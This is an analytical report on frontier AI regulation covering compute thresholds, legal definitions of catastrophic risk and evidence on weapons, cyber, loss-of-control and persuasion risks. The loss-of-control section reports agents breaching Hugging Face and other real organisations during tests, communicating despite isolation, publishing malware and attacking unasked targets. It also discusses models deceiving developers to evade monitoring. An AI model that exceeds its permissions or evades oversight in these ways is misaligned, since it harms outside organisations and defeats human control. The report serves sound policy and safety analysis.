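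An earlier draft by the same two members would have exempted every developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. A company with billions from investors but nothing to sell yet could have trained a frontier model without any duties. The FRONTIER Act has no revenue requirement for its lowest tier, so such a company would have to publish a report on its model and report serious incidents. It still would not have the duties of large developers, because the higher tiers cover only developers that meet both a revenue and a spending threshold.

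The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The operator must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

If renting an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, costs $2.50 an hour and the chip runs at 40% of its top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, $100 million buys roughly 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On these assumptions, training Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $67 million, which is below the threshold, and training Grok 4 would cost nearly $900 million. If cloud prices halved, $100 million would buy twice as much computing, more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a model could be trained with more computing before the law covered it. The bill also refers to computing used to "develop" a system, so failed experiments might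 count toward the threshold along with the final training run.

The revenue test is a bigger problem because a company earns nothing from a model before releasing it. Unless it earned $500 million in its first few weeks, a system released in November would probably not meet the test until the year after next, and the developer may well have replaced it by then. The Secretary of Homeland Security could perhaps avoid this by treating successive versions as one technology, since the bill requires the Secretary to update the bill's definitions every year.

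Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out a related gap in Lieu's bill, which covers only systems that companies offer to others. Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent using one of its unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The bill might not apply to such a case.

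Other proposals set no numerical threshold. Senator Mark Warner's bill, the Secure AI Act, defines a frontier model by its capabilities, according to the law firm King & Spalding. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar plan to ban "artificial superintelligence". Their summary defines the term as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, or are capable enough to dominate humans, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

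| Law or bill | Test for the model | Test for the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Above 10²³ FLOP and able to generate language, images or video (indicative) | None |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10²⁵ FLOP, or designated by the Commission | None |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Above 10²⁶, or above 10²³ with mainly biological sequence data | None |
| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for "large" developers |
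| New York RAISE Act | Above 10²⁶ | Revenue test for "large" developers |
| Illinois SB 315 | Framework similar to California's | Framework similar to California's |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Above 10²⁶ | None for the lowest tier; revenue and AI spending for the two higher tiers |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Computing power worth more than $100 million | Offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year |
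| Secure AI Act (bill) | Capabilities | Not a main part of the definition |
| Sanders–Casar plan | Capabilities at or above human level, or enough to dominate humans | None announced |

### Objections to measuring compute

The main objection to compute thresholds is that compute is a poor guide to danger. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds*, Hooker (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that thresholds as governments have written them will probably fail to reduce risk. One of her reasons is that small models keep outperforming much larger ones released a year or two earlier.

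Better algorithms explain part of this. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A model with that ability would then be just as dangerous but far below the American threshold. The rate is uncertain, and the compute needed for dangerous abilities may fall more slowly than the compute needed for general performance, but any steady decline eventually brings equally dangerous models below a fixed threshold.

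Distillation is a faster way to stay under a compute threshold. Training the student model may take little compute, and the compute used to train the teacher doesn't count. The AI Act's recitals do count the compute used to generate synthetic training data. But running a model takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a teacher with 400 billion active parameters could generate a trillion tokens for 8 × 10²³ FLOP. Adding this to the student's total would rarely push it over the threshold. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute.

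SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act explicitly count compute spent on reinforcement learning, and the EU counts work that improves a model before release. Reinforcement learning is therefore less of a problem for current laws than critics sometimes suggest. Brundage and colleagues, for example, warn against relying on pre-training compute because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's performance. Reinforcement learning compute is still hard to calculate. The model writes many attempts and the developer may use only some of them to adjust the weights, so C = 6ND is no longer reliable.

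None of the compute tests in the table counts the computing power used to run a finished model, although this now also adds to what a model can do. The same weights, with the same training compute, could therefore be harmless in a chatbot that uses little computing power and dangerous in a system that uses a lot. Brundage and colleagues regard this as another reason not to rely on one way of using compute.

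A single compute threshold may not suit every kind of model. The California Report notes that models of images, language and biology use very different amounts of compute. The Biden order addressed one such difference by setting a separate threshold for biological models, but a regulator would need evidence to choose a threshold for each field. Training compute also does not measure how many people use a model or what they use it for.

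### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) accept many of these limits but still consider compute the best available way to decide which models deserve a closer look, because a regulator can measure it cheaply and early. They argue that regulators should then use other evidence to decide what the developer has to do. In the California Report, Bommasani and colleagues similarly advise against using training compute alone and say it may work best as an initial filter.

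Using a threshold only as a first filter is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because a company with a large but harmless model goes through a short check and then has little more to do. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, since nobody examines those models at the second stage. The threshold therefore has to be low enough to miss very few of them.

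The EU's rules come closest to using the threshold as a first filter. Developers can argue that a model above it poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models from below it. California's law also has a second stage, because large developers must themselves assess the risks of models above the threshold, but it has no way to bring in a dangerous model below 10²⁶.

The number of covered models also affects whether a filter is practical. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP. JD Supra cites a projection that, if current trends continue, there will be around 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures count models, and one company may make many of them. A regulator could probably examine 30 models closely, but 200 would require far more staff or a quicker first check.

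As chips become cheaper and companies build larger models, more models cross a law's training-compute threshold, which gives lawmakers a reason to raise it. But they also have a reason to lower it, because better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable. If a government adjusts the threshold only to keep the number of covered models small, it could end up exempting models more dangerous than the ones that first worried it.

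### Other ways to choose

The California Report recommends choosing a measure that fits the purpose of the law. If the aim is to protect start-ups, for example, an exemption based on revenue makes sense. If the aim is to stop people misusing a model in cyberattacks, tests of how well it can help carry them out are more relevant. If lawmakers worry about society depending on a few models, they could count users.

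| Measure | When it is known | Cost of measuring | How a company might avoid it | What it may miss | What it may wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Low | Distil a stronger model, or use more compute after release | Efficient, distilled and narrow models | Large models with few dangerous abilities |
| Capability tests | After training | High | Test without much effort | Abilities that the testers failed to find | Models that do well in tests but are little help in practice |
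| Revenue | From company accounts | Low | Delay sales | Well-funded laboratories with no product | Large companies that are only trying out AI |
| Spending on AI | From company accounts | Moderate | Classify costs as something else | Small, efficient developers | Companies that spend heavily on weak models |
| Number of users | After release | Low for a hosted model, very high for an open-weight one | Limit access, or release through several companies | Internal models and dangerous models with few users | Popular but harmless models |

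Capability tests fit the purpose of frontier rules best because they measure what governments are worried about, but they can't be run before a model is trained. If Congress banned the development of systems that match human cognitive performance, a company could start training one without knowing whether it was breaking the law. Regulators would have to predict the system's capabilities from something else, probably training compute. There is also no agreed test for whether a system matches human performance, and no agreement on which humans it has to match.

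Counting users makes more sense for harms that grow as more people rely on a model. The EU already applies stricter rules to online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users there. But a user threshold could miss the most dangerous model available if only a few approved customers can use it, and the developer of an open-weight model doesn't know how many people run it.

Brundage and colleagues point out that some people would rather accept unnecessary audits than let a dangerous system go unaudited, while others would choose the opposite. They suggest that technically skilled regulators could quickly exempt companies that a rule covers by mistake. This would reduce the burden of a low threshold, but only if the regulator had enough skilled staff to handle exemption requests.

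### Regulating the company

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that frontier AI rules should focus on large developers instead of individual models. A law could, for instance, cover a company based on how much it spends on AI research and development. The rules would then apply to how the company works, including its security, its unreleased models and its use of AI in its own research.

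This avoids several of the problems above. A developer couldn't escape the rules by splitting its work among smaller models, or by distilling its best model into one below 10²⁶ operations. Regulators wouldn't need to decide whether an update had created a new model. A small company that fine-tuned someone else's model wouldn't have to meet rules meant for a company with billions of dollars.

Thresholds based on company size can miss a small company that makes a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues give the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of a small company with an influential model, and they caution against thresholds based on ordinary measures such as staff numbers. Even Anthropic and OpenAI may look small by such measures, while a huge company in another industry could be covered because it is experimenting with AI. A test based on AI spending largely avoids covering companies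 that are only experimenting, but it can still miss efficient developers because they spend less.

Existing laws combine the two approaches. SB 53 starts with the model and adds duties for richer companies. The FRONTIER Act is closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's idea because its higher tiers depend partly on AI spending, regardless of how the company accounts for it. But even a very large developer has no duties under the bill until it starts training a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, and the safety framework it must then publish has to cover only its frontier models.

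### Changing the thresholds

Any of these numbers will become outdated, so it matters who can change them. The California Report recommends that governments be able to replace the measure itself as well as adjust the figure. The EU Commission has the broadest power, since it can amend the 10²⁵ threshold and add other indicators. In California, the Department of Technology must review the main definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to enact.

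A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further in keeping control with elected politicians. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to submit them to a Department of Energy testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Changing the definition of a covered model would take a joint resolution of Congress, so an agency could not extend the law on its own, but Congress might take years to respond to a technical change.

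The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise, but not lower, its compute, revenue and spending thresholds, with a review at least every two years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) also describes this power as one to increase the thresholds. The aim is to cover only the models and developers that present catastrophic risk as algorithms and hardware improve. But if better algorithms made models below 10²⁶ FLOP dangerous, the under secretary could not include them, and Congress would have to pass another law.

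## Which harms count as risks to public safety, and the evidence for each

Lawmakers set thresholds for computing power because they feared particular harms. The harms they treat as severe risks to public safety would kill or injure dozens of people or cause enormous damage. Such harms involve physical harm or the disruption of services people depend on, such as hospitals and electricity, and they affect people who never chose to use the product.

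This last feature explains much of the case for government action. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it, and a customer it harms may be able to sue. A person who catches an engineered disease, or whose hospital loses its computers in a cyberattack, has no agreement with an AI company and may never learn that a model played a part. The company may also be unable to pay for damage on that scale.

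### How the laws define severe harm

California's SB 53 uses the term "catastrophic risk". The text of the law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets several conditions. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and must come from a frontier developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model. The definition therefore also covers models that a company keeps for itself or fails to guard. The developer's conduct must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. All of this harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

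- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or in the same way does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition about human oversight applies to cyberattacks but not to weapons. If a criminal directs every step of a cyberattack and a model does the difficult technical work, the attack falls outside that part of the definition, even if it causes $2 billion in damage.

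SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form without a foundation model, such as in a textbook. It excludes lawful federal activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that an amendment to New York's RAISE Act replaced its original term with California's "catastrophic risk". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now has the same thresholds, routes to harm and exclusions as SB 53. The Illinois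 definition is virtually identical to the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

The states also define a "critical safety incident", which a developer must report. The threshold for these incidents is sometimes much lower. A single injury is enough if it results from loss of control of a frontier model or from theft of its weights. No injury is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but the deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

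The EU's AI Act uses the broader term "systemic risk" and sets no minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely through the products and services that other companies build on the model.

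Developers can sign a Code of Practice to help show that they comply with the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that developers must always assess under the Code: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives major accidents, threats to critical sectors and harm to democratic processes as examples.

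| | California, New York and Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Legal term | Catastrophic risk | Systemic risk |
| Minimum harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss | No number, but a significant impact on the EU market |
| Must one incident cause it? | Yes | No |
| Weapons | Expert-level help | Named in the Code |
| Cyberattack | Only without meaningful human oversight | Named in the Code |
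| Loss of control | Evading the developer or user | Named in the Code |
| Manipulation | Not listed | Named in the Code |
| Fundamental rights | Not listed | Among the other risks to consider |

### Harms near the boundary

Suppose criminals use cloned voices and faces to defraud 100,000 people of $15,000 each, a total of $1.5 billion. None of the victims chose to use the model. If people ran the fraud, the American definition would probably not cover it, because theft counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If an AI agent ran the whole fraud, a court would have to decide whether 100,000 thefts were a single incident. EU law has no single-incident requirement, but a developer could argue that the risk isn't specific to advanced models, since older and cheaper tools can also clone a voice.

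Biased decisions can affect even more people. A hiring system that rejects qualified applicants because of their race may do lasting harm, but it doesn't injure them physically and fits none of the American routes. In the EU, such discrimination could count as a systemic risk to fundamental rights if it arose from an advanced model's capabilities. But simple scoring software can discriminate just as badly, so a law limited to frontier models would miss many cases.

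Families have sued OpenAI and Character.AI over the suicides of people who had used their chatbots. These deaths are the most serious kind of physical harm, but each is a separate incident, and the person who died had usually chosen to use the product. Even if chatbots contributed to more than 50 suicides in a year, this would probably not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The EU definition fits better because it includes public health and the reach of a model.

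Sudden job losses would harm many people who never used the model that replaced them. But losing a job is not physical harm, lost wages are not ordinarily property damage, and replacing staff is not on the American list. The EU's phrase "society as a whole" is broad enough to include mass unemployment, though unemployment benefits or retraining would help more than testing a model before release.

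Fifty suicides are as serious as fifty deaths in an attack. The stronger reason for treating the two kinds of harm differently is that regulators can learn from early cases of fraud, discrimination or chatbot harm and then make companies change their products, while a government that waited for the first engineered pandemic might act too late to prevent millions of deaths. This supports precautions against rare disasters, but only if there is some evidence that models make them more likely.

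### Biological and chemical weapons

For weapons, the main measure is uplift, or how much better people do with a model than with their other resources alone. A model may answer many biology questions correctly and still provide little uplift if its user lacks the practical skill to apply its advice.

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' knowledge helps beginners in a real laboratory.

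Their trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It had 153 participants with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Seventy-seven, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The other 76 had only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they used is not known to cause disease. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

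The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the group with access to models (5.2%) succeeded, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

With only nine successes in total, the trial can't rule out a substantial effect in either direction. The 95% confidence interval runs from models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had expected success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

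Other results slightly favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but this difference was not statistically significant either. The group with models got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that models made success in a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They concluded that the benefit was probably modest.

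The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because beginners needed to see what to do with their hands. People who used the models more did not do better in the cell-growing task.

Participants had some advantages over an attacker, since they had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or combine the tasks into one project. But they were beginners with four hours' training in using AI, and the models are now more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst risk from frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum, which developers fund, helped pay for the trial and advised on parts of its design but had no authority over it.

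Results from tasks done on computers are less reassuring. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet across eight sets of biosecurity tasks. Earlier exercises by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND had found no significant improvement in written work when people used models. The newer result comes from stronger models and different tasks, so comparing it with the earlier ones doesn't show precisely how much models have improved.

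Chan and colleagues conclude that uplift exists but mainly affects digital work. They also describe an opposing view, that researchers exaggerate how much the need for practical skill protects the public. Supporters of this view found that current models could accurately guide someone through recovering a live virus from commercially made DNA. Accurate instructions are necessary, but the finding does not show how many people could carry them out.

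Developers' judgements have grown more worrying since the models in the trial came out. In its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' findings, because a skilled team with a laboratory can use advice that a beginner cannot. Chan and colleagues point out that well-resourced groups may gain less in relative terms, but that even a small improvement could matter more when they already have specialists and equipment.

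The public has to rely largely on companies to judge these risks, and some of the companies' tests are small. The American developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by asking novices to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), participants did no laboratory work, the test covered only one virus, and the result was not statistically significant. The test therefore provides little evidence of either danger or safety.

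The *International AI Safety Report*, published by Bengio and colleagues in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts, states that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices making biological weapons. The developers acted as a precaution, so their decision does not show that the models would have provided such help.

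In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a fivefold uplift in a future version of the trial would correspond to a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is only a judgement, but it illustrates that a large increase in laboratory success need not mean an equally large increase in danger, since an attacker must also want to cause an outbreak, obtain materials and avoid discovery.

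Narrow biological models are a separate concern. Researchers have used them to generate the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. According to Chan and colleagues, no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in experiments.

The best-known evidence on chemical weapons still comes from a narrow drug-discovery model that generated toxic molecules. An attacker would then have to make, store and spread the chemical.

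### Cyberattack

The evidence is stronger for cyberattack, partly because a model can carry out an attack on a computer without a person's manual skill. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) built a simulated company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model completed 22 steps on average.

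The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the model, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result shows that a model can link many stages of an attack on a weakly defended network, but not that it could take over a well-defended one. Similarly, no model broke into a fully protected target in OpenAI's later browser tests.

UK AISI also measures the length of tasks a model can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. Near the end of 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months for cyber tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), it reported faster progress. Using METR's separate data on software tasks, it calculated that the length of tasks models complete 80% of the time was doubling every 4.2 months.

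If a model could reliably do a one-hour task and that length doubled every 4.2 months, it could do a task of about seven hours a year later. With a doubling time of eight months, it could do one of a little under three hours. These estimates don't directly measure damage, since a short attack may do more harm than a long one, for example by shutting down a hospital. The trend also may not continue.

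Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws. Bengio and colleagues agree that criminals and state-linked groups already use general-purpose AI in their operations, but say it remains uncertain whether attackers or defenders will benefit more. The answer may differ between organisations. A large software company can quickly repair the flaws a model finds, but a small hospital with old equipment may have nobody to do it.

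### Loss of control

Loss of control means an AI system acts outside human direction in a way people cannot easily stop or correct. Until 2026, most evidence about it came from tests and theoretical arguments. Since then, developers' agents have entered real systems that belong to other organisations.

The best-documented case is the attack of 11–13 July 2026 on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack during a test of their hacking abilities, and it moved to contain them.

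METR investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them, rather than to steal the answers. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation.

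Anthropic checked its own tests and found similar problems. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), three Anthropic models had entered the systems of real organisations during incorrectly configured tests since April. One model published malicious software that ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Later that month, according to AP, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites, and the company paused the training of its latest models.

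In June, a developer's agent also reached the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, which led to a legislative response there. Because Medicare is an essential service, this case is closer to the harms lawmakers fear than a break-in at a software company is, although gaining access to a service is different from disrupting it.

These incidents show that agents can exceed their permissions and harm outsiders without a criminal directing them, but not that an agent can survive a determined effort to shut it down. Human mistakes in setting up the tests contributed to the incidents. That is only partly reassuring, because companies will keep making such mistakes as they run more agents.

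A law that focuses on the worst outcomes can exclude incidents that warn of them. The Hugging Face attack, for example, may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. Nobody has reported any deaths or injuries from it, and the known damage is far below $1 billion. It would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed materially increased catastrophic risk.

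Test results conflict on whether newer models stay within their permissions better. In OpenAI's own evaluation, the newer GPT-6 Astra kept to its permitted targets better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But UK AISI found the opposite in a simulation, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026). Without being asked, a pre-release version of Astra that lacked OpenAI's cyber filters attacked outside targets through their software suppliers in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Good conduct in one test may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

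Experts disagree most about scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Bengio and colleagues reported in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed for this but were improving at relevant ones, such as working independently. Some experts find such scenarios implausible, while others think they are likely enough to justify preparing now.

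The incidents since then have weakened the claim that agents will stay where developers put them. They have done less to settle the larger disagreement, which depends on whether future systems would resist correction for long periods and whether people could still stop them.

### Persuasion

A model could also cause harm by changing what people believe or do. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), a preprint from UK AISI and the University of Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

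The donation result matters because participants did something that cost them money, whereas much research on persuasion only asks people whether their opinions changed. But the experiments don't show that a model could change an election or cause mass violence. A political campaign has to get people's attention first, and its opponents can use AI too. Bengio and colleagues found good experimental evidence that AI can persuade people, but little evidence of widespread manipulation in practice.

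Persuasion is also the hazard that fits the usual idea of public safety least well. Changing someone's mind is normally lawful and may be good for them, as when a doctor persuades a patient to take medicine. The EU's Code therefore refers to "harmful" manipulation, which leaves developers to judge both whether a model persuades people and whether the result is harmful. The American definition would cover persuasion only if it led to one of the listed acts, such as an agent tricking people out of money on a huge scale.

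### Do these risks crowd out present harms?

Shortly before the Bletchley summit in 2023, more than 100 organisations and individuals signed an open letter to the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress and two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group, coordinated it. The signatories objected that the summit focused on remote dangers and largely excluded the workers and communities that AI already affected. Their examples included people losing their jobs because of an algorithm or failing to get a loan because of their postcode.

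The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued around the same time that AI safety should include the harms people already experience. The AI Now Institute in New York has made a related criticism. In *Mind the Gap* (2024), Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker argue that concern about hypothetical biological and chemical weapons has drawn attention away from armed forces' existing use of foundation models to conduct surveillance and choose targets. SB 53 does not resolve this criticism, because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

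The usual reply is that governments can regulate both kinds of harm. California did so in 2025, when it enacted more than a dozen AI laws, including SB 53, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025). Other states were considering bills on frontier models, companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decisions, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). Another law firm, Fisher Phillips, notes that most state AI laws and proposals concern bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and that New York's RAISE Act is unusual in focusing on catastrophe. In American state legislatures, at least, rules on frontier models have not displaced rules on other AI harms.

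The reply is less convincing about money and expertise. Few people can test advanced models, and those who spend a year on biological weapons can't spend it examining hiring software. Some measures help with both kinds of harm, such as giving outside researchers access to models and requiring companies to report incidents. But a regulator with a small technical staff still has to decide which cases to investigate first, and people who have already lost a job or a loan have good reason to ask how much priority their cases will get.

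## The case for regulating the model itself, and the case against

Governments already regulate many uses of AI, for example in medical devices and lending. Rules for frontier models go further, because they give the developer duties before anyone has chosen a use. Anderljung and colleagues made an influential argument for this in 2023, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, and the developer may not notice them.
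2. Once a model is in wide use, nobody can reliably stop people using it to cause harm.
3. Capabilities spread quickly, including to criminals and hostile governments that no regulator can reach.
4. Developers do not bear the full cost of the harm, so they will do too little to prevent it.
5. Rules that cover only particular uses will therefore act too late or miss the people responsible.
6. So rules must reach the development of a model as well as its release and use.

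The paper names the first three premises the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem. It is less explicit about the fourth, which rests on a remark about "negative externalities" (harms to outsiders) and on its claim that self-regulation will probably not be enough.

The problems also make each other worse. A developer can't design a safeguard against a capability it doesn't know about, and discovering the capability does little good if someone has already copied the weights.

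### Unexpected capabilities

As developers train larger models on more data, the models' average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly, and researchers can forecast it well. Specific abilities are harder to forecast. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. This is narrower than the meaning the Stanford researchers gave the word in 2021.

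GPT-3 models scored close to zero on two- and three-digit arithmetic until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when the score jumped. On a test of whether a model understands a word's meaning in context, the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's basic design might be to blame. Google's PaLM later passed the test at about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP without the design changes they had proposed. A regulator who had accepted their explanation would have expected larger models of the same kind to keep failing.

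Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged this account in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They argued that the jumps come mainly from the way researchers score the answers. If a task needs L correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, then the chance of a fully correct answer is about:

**accuracy = pᴸ**

The formula assumes independent errors, which is not quite true, but it reproduces the published jumps fairly well. Suppose a sum has a ten-digit answer, each digit is one token, and each model in a series took ten times as much compute to train as the one before.

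| Model | Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| C | 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| F | 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The number of wrong digits falls by about one from each model to the next. But a researcher who gives credit only for a perfect answer sees almost no correct answers from the first three models and then a leap. On a test with 100 questions, model A would probably score zero and appear unable to do the task at all.

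When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models by counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved smoothly with size. When they kept the all-or-nothing score but asked many more questions, even the smallest models did better than chance. They found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two all-or-nothing scores. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, Schaeffer thought the result might end the worry about large models having unpredictable capabilities.

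That conclusion goes too far, because the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters for safety. Anderljung and colleagues point out that crash frequency is what matters for a self-driving car. Similarly, an intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to enter a network is still outside it. A regulator who saw model C in the table get 2.8% of answers right might not expect the score to reach 35% two models later.

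Schaeffer and colleagues could reply that the regulator should have tracked how many digits the model got right, but this works only if someone knows beforehand which smooth measure predicts the result that matters. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, gives the sum 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a measure of this kind tracked fully correct answers poorly in a word-unscrambling task.

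Wei and colleagues had considered the scoring explanation in 2022 and judged it incomplete, because jumps also appeared in tasks where the model only has to choose a category. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) partly supports them. It found that scores on two broad knowledge tests turned sharply upwards once the prediction error fell below a certain level, even under smooth measures.

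*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), by Schaeffer, Schoelkopf, Miranda, Koyejo and others, studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice tests. On one set of science questions, the probability a model gave to the right answer, out of everything it could have written, rose closely with compute for about 90% of the questions. When the right answer was compared only with the listed alternatives, the same was true of only about 40%. A larger model may give more probability to the right answer and also to one particular wrong answer, so a forecast has to predict both, even when it uses a smooth score.

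In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably with scale on only 18 (39%). On the others, performance was noisy, rose suddenly, showed no trend or got worse. They add that better methods may yet make forecasts of task performance reliable.

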